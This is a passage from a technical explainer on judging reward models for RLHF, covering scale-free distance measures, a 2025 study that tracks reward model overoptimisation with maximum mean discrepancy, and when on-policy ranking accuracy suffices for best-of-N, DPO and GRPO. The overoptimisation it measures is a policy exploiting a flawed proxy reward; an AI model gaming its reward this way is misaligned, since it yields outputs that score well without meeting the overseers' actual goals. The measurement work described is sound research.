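Unlike accuracy, such distances take the size of the gaps into account, but they are designed to remove overall scale. A reward model whose gaps were all 1,000 times smaller than the ground truth's would have a distance of 0 from it. In the four-output example, with outputs weighted by the policy's probabilities, the distance from the ground truth is 0.58 for model A and 0.59 for model B, although the policy initially improves much faster with B. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* objects more generally that these measures don't account for policy-gradient optimisation. An error can slow training even if it preserves the order of policies, and some errors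 that change the order do no harm.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) adapts the idea to RLHF. It standardises the proxy and ground-truth scores, then measures the distance between their distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy. The paper argues that comparing average rewards overlooks differences among high-scoring outputs, which affect training more. It repeats the evaluation every 300 training steps on 2,000 unseen AlpacaFarm instructions, so the comparison tracks the changing policy.

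But two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and assign those scores to different outputs. Model D in the earlier length example gives four outputs the same set of scores as the ground truth, but in an order uncorrelated with quality. Comparing only the distributions would show no difference, so it cannot replace accuracy or covariance. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these distances predicts RLHF results across many reward models.

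### When accuracy alone is enough

For best-of-N sampling, a developer can normally rely on ranking accuracy, measured on the policy's own outputs for the prompts that users will send. The same applies when the reward model only picks the preferred output in each pair, as it typically does for DPO. For GRPO with two outputs per prompt, on-policy accuracy again provides most of the relevant information.

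Accuracy is also needed to choose between candidate reward models with similar variance. In the Pythia replication with the policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, the trained reward models had similar variance, and on-policy accuracy ranked them almost correctly while variance did not.

Finally, a developer can discard reward models with very low benchmark accuracy before sampling any outputs, and spend the labelling budget on the rest. *RewardBench 2* describes good benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.
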